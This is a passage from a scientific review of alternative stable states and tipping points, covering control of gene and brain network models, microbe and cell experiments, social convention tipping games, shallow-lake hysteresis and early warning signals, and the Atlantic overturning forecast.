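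The controller must not restore the parameter too soon. At h = 0.5, the ball (again in syrup) takes about 5 units of time to get from −1 to the position of the old hilltop. At h = 0.4, barely past the threshold, it takes about 17. In Wang and colleagues' gene models, the minimum duration of the change also grew rapidly near the threshold.

To plan longer routes, Wang and colleagues draw an "attractor network", in which each node is a stable state and a link from one node to another means that temporarily changing one parameter can move the system from the first state to the second. In a two-gene circuit with four stable states, three adjustable parameters were enough to reach every state from every other, though sometimes only through a third state. One such route required raising one parameter from 1.0 to 1.4 for 23 units of time, then another from 0.2 to 4.2 for 32. The second change is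 a 21-fold increase, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as using relatively small changes. In a three-gene circuit with eight stable states, some links were missing, such as the one from the state in which all three genes are highly active to the one in which all three are nearly inactive.

They also studied the T-cell network that Cornelius and colleagues had used. For 48 of its 142 interactions, temporarily changing that interaction alone moved the network from a cancer state to the normal state. For one of these interactions, they then tested changes that stopped short of the threshold, with noise added. In 1,000 runs for each setting, the noise sometimes completed the transition. The success rate rose with the strength of the noise and fell as the change stopped further from the threshold. The theory of escape predicts this, because an incomplete change still lowers the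 barrier. Noise therefore reduced the control signal needed but made the success of any single attempt uncertain.

Wang and colleagues saw no need to test whether a parameter change could move the network from the normal state back to cancer. That possibility would matter for a treatment, because the same noise continues to act on the cell after treatment.

### Which nodes to control in a model brain

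In *Applications of optimal nonlinear control to a whole-brain network of FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillators*, Chouzouris, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested whether the wiring of a network shows which nodes to control. Their model has 94 brain regions, each represented by a simple oscillator that can be at rest or active. They took the strengths of the connections from scans of 12 people. Under some conditions the whole network has two stable states, and the researchers calculated the inputs that would switch it from one to the other with the smallest sum of penalties for missing the target, using energy and controlling many regions. The tests did not include noise.

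The best input for moving the network from rest to oscillation pushed all the regions in time with the network's natural frequency and grew gradually stronger, much as one pushes a swing. The best input for returning it to rest was a short pulse in one direction and then the other, followed by small corrections. Restricting the input to fewer regions increased the energy needed.

Which regions were most important depended on the background input that all regions received. A region oscillates strongly only if its total input is within a certain range. When the background input was low, the hubs, which are the regions with the strongest connections, were the most likely to reach this range because their connections provided extra input, and they then drove the other regions. When the background input was high, the hubs received too much input, and the weakly connected regions drove the network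 instead.

An earlier study concluded that measures from linear control theory, which are based only on the brain's wiring, could predict the effects of stimulating it. Chouzouris and colleagues confirmed this for the transition from rest to oscillation, but not for other tasks. The gene networks in the 2011 paper by Cornelius and colleagues were also much easier to steer through their hubs, the nodes with the most connections. The driver nodes of linear theory, which are used to steer a network to any possible state, tend not to be hubs.

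### The effect of errors in the model

All these methods calculate the intervention from the system's equations. Wells and colleagues say that theirs requires a quantitative model and leave systems without one to future research. If the equations are slightly wrong, the controller may send the system into the wrong basin.

Suppose a controller treats the ball's track as level when h is actually −0.05. The hilltop is then at about 0.05 instead of 0. If the controller pushes the ball to 0.02, the ball rolls back to the left. A push to 0.3 would have worked despite the error. The search by Cornelius and colleagues is prone to this failure because it stops at the first state it finds inside the target's basin, which is usually close to the edge.

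Their remedy is a second calculation that starts from this state and searches for an allowed state from which the system reaches the target as quickly as possible. Such states tend to be deeper inside the basin. To test it, they calculated pushes for gene networks of 10 and 20 nodes and then changed every parameter at random by up to 5%. The original pushes often failed, while the adjusted ones succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The adjusted pushes also almost always succeeded under noise, up to nearly the highest level tested. They were less reliable in the two-variable particle model, succeeding about 70% of the time in one task and 90% in another at the highest noise level.

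These tests are easier than most real problems. Cornelius and colleagues discarded any set of parameters for which the target state no longer existed, and their equations always had the correct form, whereas a real model may leave out an interaction or an entire stable state. The remedy also works only if the constraints allow a push well inside the basin, and some basins have no such interior. In a "riddled" basin, every point has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it. The search succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on a system with such a basin, but in practice even a tiny error could send the system to the wrong state.

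When the controller works by changing barriers, errors mainly affect the predicted rates. In the worm model, where ε is 0.007, an error of 0.01 in the action changes a rate by a factor of four. That may not matter if the barriers differ greatly, as they do in the pancreas model, but it could easily cancel a threefold improvement.

Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence if both use the same model. Cornelius et al. and Wang et al. both found ways to move the T-cell network out of its cancer state, but they adapted their equations from the same earlier description of the network, so an error in that description would affect both results.

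None of these models includes parts that adapt to the controller. Their genes, generators and brain regions react to an intervention, but always according to the same equations. Real cancer cells can evolve resistance to a drug, and people can learn to get around a policy. A single push gives them little time to adapt if the system settles quickly. Changing the barriers gives them longer, because the change has to stay in place until fluctuations move the system, which could give cancer cells 20 weeks to adapt.

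## Laboratory experiments on microbes, cells and human groups

In the laboratory, researchers can control conditions and repeat a test on many copies of a system. This lets them observe the same system in two different states under identical conditions, which they rarely see elsewhere. In such experiments, they have moved bacteria, yeast, mouse cells and groups of people from one stable state to another.

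### A switch made of two genes

In *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) built a system with two stable states. They gave the bacterium two genes, each of which makes a protein that blocks the other, so whichever gene is active keeps the other off. The cells make a green fluorescent protein in only one of the two states, so an observer can see which state they are in.

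Gardner and colleagues described the circuit with two equations:

du/dt = α₁/(1 + v^β) − u

dv/dt = α₂/(1 + u^γ) − v

Here u and v are the amounts of the two blocking proteins. The first term in each equation is production, which falls as the other protein accumulates, and the second is loss through decay and dilution. The constants α₁ and α₂ are the maximum production rates, and the exponents β and γ set how sharply the blocking takes effect. Two stable states require at least one of β and γ to be greater than 1 and the production rates to be in balance. For one circuit, Gardner and colleagues used α₁ = 156.25, α₂ = 15.6, β = 2.5 and γ = 1. The equations then have stable states at about u = 156, v = 0.1 (dark cells) and u = 0.33, v = 11.7 (glowing cells). The two proteins' effects on each other aren't symmetric, so this circuit has two basins of attraction but no energy function.

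The researchers turned the cells on by growing them for six hours with 2 millimolar IPTG, a chemical that disables the first protein. The cells kept glowing after the researchers washed the IPTG away. Heating the cells to 42 °C, which disables the second protein, turned them off, and they stayed off after cooling. Control bacteria with only part of the circuit returned to their original state each time. In the clearest test of hysteresis, the researchers grew two cultures in the same plain medium for 22 hours, one that had previously received IPTG and one that had not. Each culture kept its own state throughout.

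Five of the six versions of the circuit worked as switches. The sixth had only one stable state, probably because one of its proteins blocked too weakly for the production rates to balance. Even designers who choose all the parts can miss the range of parameter values in which both states exist.

Experimenters can also be unsure how an individual cell will respond. When Gardner and colleagues tested 13 concentrations of IPTG, most cells stayed dark up to about 40 micromolar and glowed at higher concentrations. Near this threshold, the culture split into glowing and dark cells because random variation in gene activity tipped only some of them into glowing. The standard dose of 2 millimolar, 50 times the threshold, removed this uncertainty.

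Even a strong dose must last long enough to switch the cells. The change from dark to glowing began after three or four hours and took up to six, because the cells had to dilute the disabled protein by growing and dividing. The change back took 35 minutes or less, because heat destabilises the other protein immediately.

### Yeast on the edge of collapse

Two stable states emerge in yeast populations that live on sucrose, because the cells break this sugar down cooperatively. A dense population can feed itself at a dilution that would starve a sparse one. In 2012 Lei Dai, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT used such populations to test the theory of warning signals. At regular intervals they moved a small part of each population into fresh medium. A dilution factor of 1,000 means that one cell in a thousand goes on to the next round, so a higher factor acts like a higher death rate.

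*Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, which reanalyses their data, puts the threshold for collapse at a dilution factor of 1,600. A later experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found a stable, dense population at 1,400 and extinction at 1,600, and estimated the threshold at about 1,505 by fitting a model. The difference in the growth required is small, since a population has to double about 10.5 times between transfers to keep up with a factor of 1,400 and about 10.6 times at 1,600.

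Fluctuations in density became larger and lasted longer as the dilution factor rose, as the theory of warning signals predicts. The researchers also tested recovery by adding a dose of salt, which damages yeast. Physics World reported that at higher dilutions the density fell further after the shock and took longer to return to normal. But the salt could also wipe out populations well below the threshold. Slow recovery was a sign that a population had become vulnerable, but it could not be used to predict when a shock would come.

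Dai and colleagues could compare replicate populations at each dilution factor, whereas a fishery manager usually has only one population, in conditions that change during measurement. Measuring for longer doesn't fully solve this. According to the paper on the later experiment, noise is highest relative to the signal near the threshold, so an observer has to watch longest there. Further work with the same yeast also found rising fluctuations when nutrients declined, but how well the signals performed depended on the kind of stress.

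### Returning specialised cells to the stem-cell state

An embryo's cells can become any type of cell in the body, while a mature skin cell normally stays a skin cell. *Experimental and Computational Approaches to Direct Cell Reprogramming* recounts that in 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured development as a landscape of ridges and valleys that leads a cell to its final type. Later experiments with frogs showed that specialised cells keep their complete genetic material, so it seemed possible to return them to an earlier state.

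In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn mature mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which closely resemble embryonic ones. They started with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic cells and narrowed them down to four, Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc, whose high activity causes the change. These four genes are a good example of what Holland calls a lever point. The researchers found them by elimination, without the equations needed to compute how to control a cell's fate.

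The converted cells keep their new state. In *Efficient Generation of iPS Cells from Skeletal Muscle Stem Cells*, a drug switched the four genes on in mouse cells, and the resulting cell lines continued as stem cells without the drug. However, switching on these genes does not reliably convert an individual cell. In the same study, only 3–10% of muscle stem cells placed singly in separate wells produced a converted line, and none of the more specialised cells did. According to *Deterministic versus stochastic model of reprogramming*, almost all treated cells start to change, but very few complete the second stage, in which the genes that maintain the stem-cell state become stably active.

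In 2009, Jacob Hanna and colleagues asked whether the cells that had not become stem cells were incapable of converting or merely slow. They put single founder cells in separate wells, let each multiply, and watched for activity of Nanog, a gene that marks stem cells. Nearly all the lines eventually produced some stem cells, but at very different times. This is strong evidence that the ability to convert is not limited to a few special founders.

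Nearly all populations can produce stem cells even if very few of the cells in each one convert. *Effects of Collective Histone State Dynamics on Epigenetic Landscape and Kinetics*, which simulates the experiment, describes each population as growing from one cell to about a million, and counts a well as a success once it has about one converted cell. Suppose each of a million cells has a one in ten million chance of converting on any day. The population then has about a 10% chance per day of producing its first stem cell, and a 95% chance of doing so within 30 days, although any given cell will almost certainly not convert in that time.

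The four genes therefore let an experimenter choose what a cell becomes, but not when it converts. On the simplest account, they lower a barrier between the two states, and random fluctuations carry the cell across it. Someone who needs stem cells by a certain date can start with enough cells to be confident that some will have converted by then, but a doctor could not use the same method to convert one particular cell by that date.

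Some of this randomness may only reflect ignorance about the starting cells. The commentary *Lucky iPSCs* discusses a type of blood-forming cell of which 10–20% converted within five to ten days, and considers whether these fast cells were privileged or just lucky. Nearly all their descendants converted too, which suggests an inherited cause, since independent luck would have spread the conversions out. These cells also divide every eight hours, or 15 to 30 times in five to ten days. If each division offers a new chance to convert, they get more chances than slower-dividing cells.

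Preparing the cells can also shorten the wait. In another study covered by the commentary, a brief pulse of one additional protein, C/EBPα, enabled immature mouse immune cells to convert within eight days. Experimenters have much more influence over the timing if they can select or prepare the starting cells.

### A committed minority in a naming game

A social convention can be stable because each person does best by following it while everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and showed them a picture of a face, which was the same in every round. Both partners typed a name for the face, gaining 10 cents if the names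 matched and losing 10 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only what their partner had typed.

Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and never switched back. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25–31%, most of the ordinary members adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, a difference of one person in a group of 24.

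*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* explains the threshold with a model in which each ordinary member remembers the last M names that partners used and chooses the most frequent one. With M = 12, this rule correctly predicted about 80% of people's choices.

A short calculation for a very large group shows where the threshold comes from. Let C be the committed share and x the share of all choices that are the new name. Let F(x) be the probability that the new name makes up more than half of 12 remembered choices, with a tie counted as half a success. For the level of use to stay steady,

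x = C + (1 − C)F(x).

If C is 20%, this has a solution in which fewer than 2% of the ordinary members use the new name. At 24%, about 7% do. Above roughly 24.2%, the low solution no longer exists, and in the only remaining steady state everybody uses the new name. The old convention disappears through a saddle-node bifurcation, as the left hollow of the double well did. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold in their simulations.

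The 25% threshold depends on the assumptions about memory and incentives. In the simulations, a memory of 100 choices raised it to about 40%. If agreeing on the new name pays twice as much as agreeing on the old one, a person should switch after hearing the new name in just over a third of recent rounds. A committed minority of less than 10% was then enough to establish it. When the old name paid twice as much, a larger minority could still succeed. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

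Time also matters, because with random pairing even a small committed minority will eventually win in this model. At some point, enough people will happen to meet a run of partners who use the new name, and once everyone has switched, nobody has a reason to switch back. Below the threshold, the old convention lasts a very long time but not forever, and real campaigners may give up before it ends. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed members moving around a network. The minority also won in most of their settings if the run was long enough, so they turned to predicting how long it would take. As with the cells, the outcome was much easier to predict than its timing.

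The experiment also did not test whether the group would keep the new name without the confederates, who used it until the game ended. Gardner and colleagues did perform a comparable test on their bacteria. The model implies that a fully converted group would keep the name, since its members would remember no other.

### Incentives, expectations and self-imposed penalties

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups whose members would all gain from a change, unlike the naming game, where neither name was better than the other. The experimenters divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20, and had randomly matched pairs choose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, one member after another began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better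 off if the whole group had switched. Anyone whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group choosing that other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

Their formula for the threshold follows from comparing the two choices. Let q be the share of the group choosing green, b the extra benefit of green and p the maximum penalty, and suppose that the penalty is proportional to the share on the other side. A person who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected cost is p(1 − q)². For blue it is pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), and green becomes the better choice when b exceeds it, which happens at

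q = ½ − b/(2p).

The threshold is 43% of the group if the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of the penalty. Some members will switch earlier because they believe others will follow. Allowing for plausible beliefs about this, the model predicts that groups will almost always change if the threshold is below 35%, and that the probability of change quickly falls to zero above that.

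| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalties | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who lead the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
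| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues report that their model was right in 96% of cases, but that figure covers only the first four conditions, where it was right for 23 of 24 groups. In the other five conditions, 16 of 30 groups changed even though the threshold was 43% throughout. The researchers attribute this to changes in people's expectations, whose size they estimated from the results. The model therefore predicts well from the payoffs, but much less well when someone tries to alter expectations.

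The poll and the public information were the most effective of these attempts. Together they worked in nine of twelve groups according to the table, although Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler give ten in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. Without changing anyone's payoffs, both measures told members what others wanted, which made it less risky to go first. Faster feedback had the opposite effect in most groups because it quickly showed potential leaders that nearly everyone was still choosing blue.

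The groups that set their own penalties most closely match the problem of a landscape that its members can change. Members who still preferred blue first set high penalties. Those who would have gained from green then raised theirs too, apparently to avoid losses during a messy transition, and people who had just received a large penalty were especially likely to do this. Five of the six groups stayed with a choice that had become worse for everyone. A controller who had calculated the threshold from the initial penalties would have underestimated it.

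### Scale, open boundaries and time

The experiments with people used small, closed groups and simple choices. Size alone may not matter much, since the threshold stayed at 24.2% from 1,000 members to 100,000 in simulations by Centola and colleagues. But larger populations are usually more varied. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) warns that models which give everyone the same preferences may overestimate how easily norms tip. For example, if a third of a population would refuse to switch even after everyone else had, a campaign can gain followers quickly and then stall.

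The researchers also decided who belonged to each group, and no second minority campaigned for the old name. Towns and online forums gain and lose members all the time, and newcomers may bring the old convention back. Experimenters working with yeast have begun to relax the restriction to closed groups. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, linked populations to one another and found that recovery slows in space as well as in time before a collapse. Close to the threshold, the effect of a damaged patch reaches further into neighbouring populations.

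All these experiments were also short. The bacteria held their states for 22 hours, a typical naming game ran for about 45 rounds, and the students' sessions lasted less than 75 minutes. In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) tested one feature of slower change, a delay between supporting a new norm and seeing it take effect. The delay made groups more likely to keep a norm they disliked. Communication helped people agree on what to do now but not on what to do later, when they were very unsure whether the change would come. Over months or years, the participants could also leave the group, organise against the minority or rewrite the rules, which no laboratory game allowed. Bacteria would have time to evolve, and a mutant that had lost the switch but grew faster could take over the culture.

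## Lakes and climate in field experiments and records

Ecologists cite shallow lakes more often than any other ecosystem as an example of two stable states. A small lake is also one of the few ecosystems that researchers can experiment on as a whole, with a neighboring untreated lake in the same weather for comparison. Researchers cannot do this with the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean, so they must judge from its single history whether a collapse is coming.

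### Clear and turbid water at the same nutrient supply

Some shallow lakes are clear, with plants growing on the bottom, while others are turbid (cloudy with algae and stirred-up mud) and have few plants. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains how each condition maintains itself. In a clear lake, the plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter tiny algae-eating animals, called zooplankton, from fish. In a turbid lake, plants get too little light to grow. Fish eat the exposed zooplankton, so the algae multiply, and waves and feeding fish keep stirring up the bare bottom.

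Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, reduce this to one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the amount of nutrients in floating algae, which make the water turbid, a is the supply of nutrients from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses them. The last term is recycling within the lake. It is small while x is well below h, rises steeply around h and levels off at r. The exponent p sets the steepness. With b, r and h all equal to 1 and p = 8, the equation gives these resting points:

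| Nutrient supply a | Clear state | Border between the basins | Turbid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | none | none | 1.68 |

The clear state disappears when the supply rises above about 0.66, but the turbid state disappears only when the supply falls below about 0.39. To make a turbid lake clear again, a manager therefore has to cut the supply about 40% below the level at which the lake turned turbid. As in the double well, the danger is easy to miss, because the clear state changes little as the lake becomes easier to tip. When the supply rises from 0.5 to 0.6, x in the clear state rises by only 0.12, but the extra turbidity needed to tip the lake, for example in a storm, falls from 0.50 to 0.28.

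A manager can also return the lake to the clear state by removing fish. At a supply of 0.5, removing enough to bring x below 1 lets the lake clear without further intervention. Scheffer and colleagues report that temporary fish removal has brought whole lakes into a lasting clear state, provided that the nutrient level was not too high. At a supply of 0.7, the same treatment works only temporarily. Starting from x = 0, turbidity first rises at a rate of 0.70, but the rate drops to 0.04 near x = 0.77, close to where the clear state used to be, so the lake stays near that level for some time before it becomes turbid. This may be why Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for about seven years after a fish removal despite very high nutrient levels.

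### The recovery of Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe, another Dutch lake, went through the full hysteresis loop. It covers about 3,000 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues found in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that its plant-dominated state disappeared in the late 1960s at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10.

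In 1979 a clean-up cut the phosphorus entering the lake from more than 3 grams per square metre per year to about 1. Chlorophyll, the green pigment that researchers use to measure algae, soon fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to about 50. But the water stayed turbid, because wind and bream, a fish that feeds in the mud, kept stirring up sediment. Plants eventually returned to the shallowest parts, and for several years the water was clear above them and turbid elsewhere. The whole lake became clear in about 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

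This looks like hysteresis, although Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone can't formally demonstrate cause and effect. Managers also flushed the lake with cleaner water in winter, and a run of severe winters preceded the plants' return. The researchers filled gaps in the record by estimating plant cover in the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants.

A more basic difficulty is that a plot of plants against phosphorus can show the same loop even if the lake has only one stable state. If plants take fifteen years to recolonise the lake, phosphorus will have fallen a long way by the time they return. Telling the two explanations apart would require holding phosphorus at, say, 0.15 milligrams per litre for decades. The lake would eventually clear if it had only one stable state, but with two it would stay turbid until something disturbed it.

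### Two experiments on whole lakes

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by causing the change themselves. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, used two neighbouring lakes in the American Midwest. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated one lake, and largemouth bass, which eat small fish, dominated the other. The researchers left the bass lake alone as a reference. They expected that adding bass to the first lake would gradually make its food web resemble the reference lake's.

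The treated lake began with 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young bass in the lake. The small fish began to gather in shoals and near the shore, larger species of zooplankton became dominant, and the amount of algae swung up and down. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

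Sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes, and the researchers calculated warning signals from the daily values of the previous 28 days. Critical slowing down, the slow recovery of a system near a threshold, should raise the variance and bring the return rate close to zero. Both happened in the treated lake in July 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, and again in 2010. The reference lake had the same weather but did not show this pattern. In the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the treated lake than in the reference lake, so the later difference is unlikely to be a permanent feature of the treated lake.

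"Early" here means before the change had finished. The near-zero return rates appeared about a year after the first bass were added to the lake, by which time 27 had been added. A manager who wanted to keep the small fish would have been warned when the change was already well under way, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether it could still be reversed at that point.

Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*, ran such a test with nutrients instead of fish. Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, are microbes whose dense growths can poison a lake. The researchers slowly enriched one experimental lake, left a second alone and enriched a third continuously. Each day they compared the variance and autocorrelation in the experimental lake with those in the untreated one. They stopped adding nutrients to the experimental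 lake when the differences passed a warning limit they had set in advance.

According to the University of Virginia (2017), where Pace worked, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. The algae declined quickly after the researchers stopped adding nutrients, and the lake became similar to the untreated one. A large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving nutrients. Since all three lakes had the same summer, this is good evidence that stopping the nutrients made the difference, but it is not evidence of two stable states. The quick decline means that either the researchers acted before the lake crossed a threshold or the lake had no threshold to cross.

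### How much one treated lake can establish

The reference lakes rule out weather as the cause, and Pace and colleagues could not choose a convenient moment to stop because they followed a fixed rule. The experiments therefore show that warning signals can appear in a real ecosystem, with storms and moving fish. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that differences between parts of an enriched lake also changed before an induced bloom, but not in an unenriched lake.

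One lake cannot show how often the method works. If a warning system succeeds in its only trial, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 5%, because a system that poor would pass a single trial one time in twenty. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) extended the testing to six whole-lake nutrient additions. By the same standard, even a perfect record in six independent trials would only show that the success rate is above about 60%. Repeated trials in one lake are not fully independent, and an experiment can permanently change a lake, which makes it impossible to repeat from the same starting point.

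The conditions were also unusually favourable. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed their experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a warning. They changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly and knew how they were altering it. They say a warning could fail elsewhere because of fast change, measurement error or interactions between several nonlinear processes. An outside shock can also cause a false alarm, and such a shock is hard to recognise without a reference lake.

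### Surveys that do not find thresholds

Researchers who compare many ecosystems at once usually see something much smoother. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses, each of which had already pooled many studies of one pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. This gave them 4,601 measured effects. They applied three tests to each meta-analysis:

| Test | Positive results out of 36 |
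|---|---|
| Does the response change as the pressure increases? | 23 |
| Does the spread of responses change abruptly? | 8 |
| Do the responses fall into two separate groups? | 0 |

Only three of the eight abrupt changes looked like a new kind of response appearing above a threshold. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that can guide management. Small pressures sometimes did large damage, and they worried that belief in a safe level of pressure encourages people to ignore it.

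Their own simulations show that the negative results are weak evidence against thresholds. Moderate noise was enough to hide the thresholds they had built into artificial data. Differences between ecosystems also hide thresholds. Suppose that twenty lakes each turn turbid abruptly, but at phosphorus levels spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 milligrams per litre. The share of turbid lakes then rises steadily across that range, so the pooled data appear to show a gradual change.

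Researchers at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and elsewhere made this point in a published reply. They added that an uncertain threshold can still be useful, because in experiments, knowing that a threshold existed was enough to make fishers stay away from it. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term ecological records, notes that sediments record several cases of ecosystems reorganising in response to outside change. Both replies are fair, but neither tells a manager where a threshold is, and on that Hillebrand and colleagues have the stronger case.

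A survey of lakes alone is a harder test for Scheffer's theory, because it compares similar systems. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) had suggested signs to look for in the field, including jumps over time and lakes that fall into two groups. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, applied tests based on these suggestions to 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They averaged the data for each lake over more and more years to remove yearly noise. If lakes have two states, averaging should leave two distinct groups, which no single line can fit well. If they have only one, a single line should fit better as more years are averaged.

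Averaging over five years improved the fit. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus accounted for 83% of the variation in five-year average chlorophyll, compared with 70% for single years from the same lakes. No second group appeared. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory of alternative stable states "does not stand the test of time". They also report that where nutrients stayed high, lakes cleared by removing fish gradually became turbid again within five to ten years. This is weaker evidence against the theory, because Scheffer's equation gives the same result at a supply of 0.7.

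The survey could have missed alternative states because it relied on phosphorus and chlorophyll. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell promptly after 1979, but mud kept the water turbid and the plants remained absent. Those two measurements alone would have shown a lake responding smoothly to cleaner water. Plants also reduce phosphorus in the water, so its concentration depends partly on the lake's state. Lakes in two different states can therefore differ in both phosphorus and chlorophyll and still fall along a single line. The researchers also looked separately at the middle range of nutrients, where two states are most likely, but only 27 lakes there had five-year averages.

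The lack of any sign of two lasting states in the chlorophyll data remains a serious result, because some sign should have appeared if most shallow lakes could stay in either state for decades at the same phosphorus level. Such lakes are probably less common than textbooks suggest, and some famous cases may be slow recoveries. A manager who doesn't know which kind of lake they have should reduce nutrients either way. The theory matters when deciding whether to remove fish as well and how long to wait before calling the effort a failure.

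### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. The flow helps maintain itself, because the salt it brings makes the northern water dense enough to sink. Melting ice and extra rain dilute that salt. In some models the circulation therefore has a second stable state, in which it is very weak or absent and northern Europe is much colder.

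In 2023 the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, both at the University of Copenhagen, estimated when the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation would collapse if greenhouse gas emissions continued on their present course. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so they used a substitute, the sea surface temperature south of Greenland since 1870 minus twice the global average warming. The variance and autocorrelation of this record had both risen.

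To estimate a date from the rising signals, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a saddle-node bifurcation at a steady pace. Near such a point, the square of the return rate is proportional to the remaining distance, so it falls along a straight line that can be extended to zero. Suppose the return rate has halved in 75 years. Its square is then a quarter of what it was, so three quarters of the distance has gone and the threshold is 25 years away. If the return rate has really fallen by only 20%, its square is still at 64% and the threshold is 133 years away, so the error in the return rate has moved the date by more than a century.

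Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the methods that fill the gaps can alter variance and autocorrelation. The temperature south of Greenland also depends on winds and clouds, not just the circulation. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to several temperature datasets and several substitute measures of the circulation, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They also objected to the assumptions of a steady approach and a particular kind of threshold, which the data can't confirm. The range of 2025 to 2095 covers only the uncertainty that remains if all these choices are right.

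Two 2025 studies of climate models, which calculate the physics of the ocean directly, reached different conclusions about whether the circulation would shut down. Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 models and found that the circulation weakened but survived even extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue beyond 2100 and found that the northern overturning eventually shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The conclusions differ partly because a weak, shallow flow can count as either survival or shutdown, and partly because most of these shutdowns came after 2100.

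As of October 2026, less than two years of the Ditlevsens' forecast window have passed, so the absence of a collapse is almost no evidence about whether they were right. Their forecast is best read as showing what would follow if one particular model of the circulation were correct. The physical mechanism and the long simulations are stronger reasons for concern than the predicted date.

### Records chosen because the system collapsed

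Researchers can check whether warning signals rose before a fishery collapsed or an ancient climate changed abruptly, but choosing records because they ended in collapse biases the test. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with no threshold approaching, and kept only the runs that happened to collapse by chance. The usual warning signals rose much more often in these runs than in unselected runs.

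This is the same bias as with the gamblers at a record balance. A record chosen because it ends in collapse includes the run of bad luck that led there, which resembles slow recovery from disturbance. Boettiger and Hastings compared this bias with the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

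A manager needs to know both how many collapsing systems give a warning and how many warnings precede a collapse. If 10 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a threshold, a method that detects 8 of them but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others will give 99 false alarms, and only about one warning in thirteen will be real. Researchers can estimate the detection rate from past collapses, provided that chance collapses have not inflated it, but they can estimate the false alarm rate only from systems that did not collapse.

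The whole-lake experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers chose the lakes before any shift had occurred and monitored an untreated lake at the same time. The Atlantic forecast also avoids it, since the circulation has not collapsed. But the forecast has no comparison system to show how often the signals rise when no collapse is approaching.

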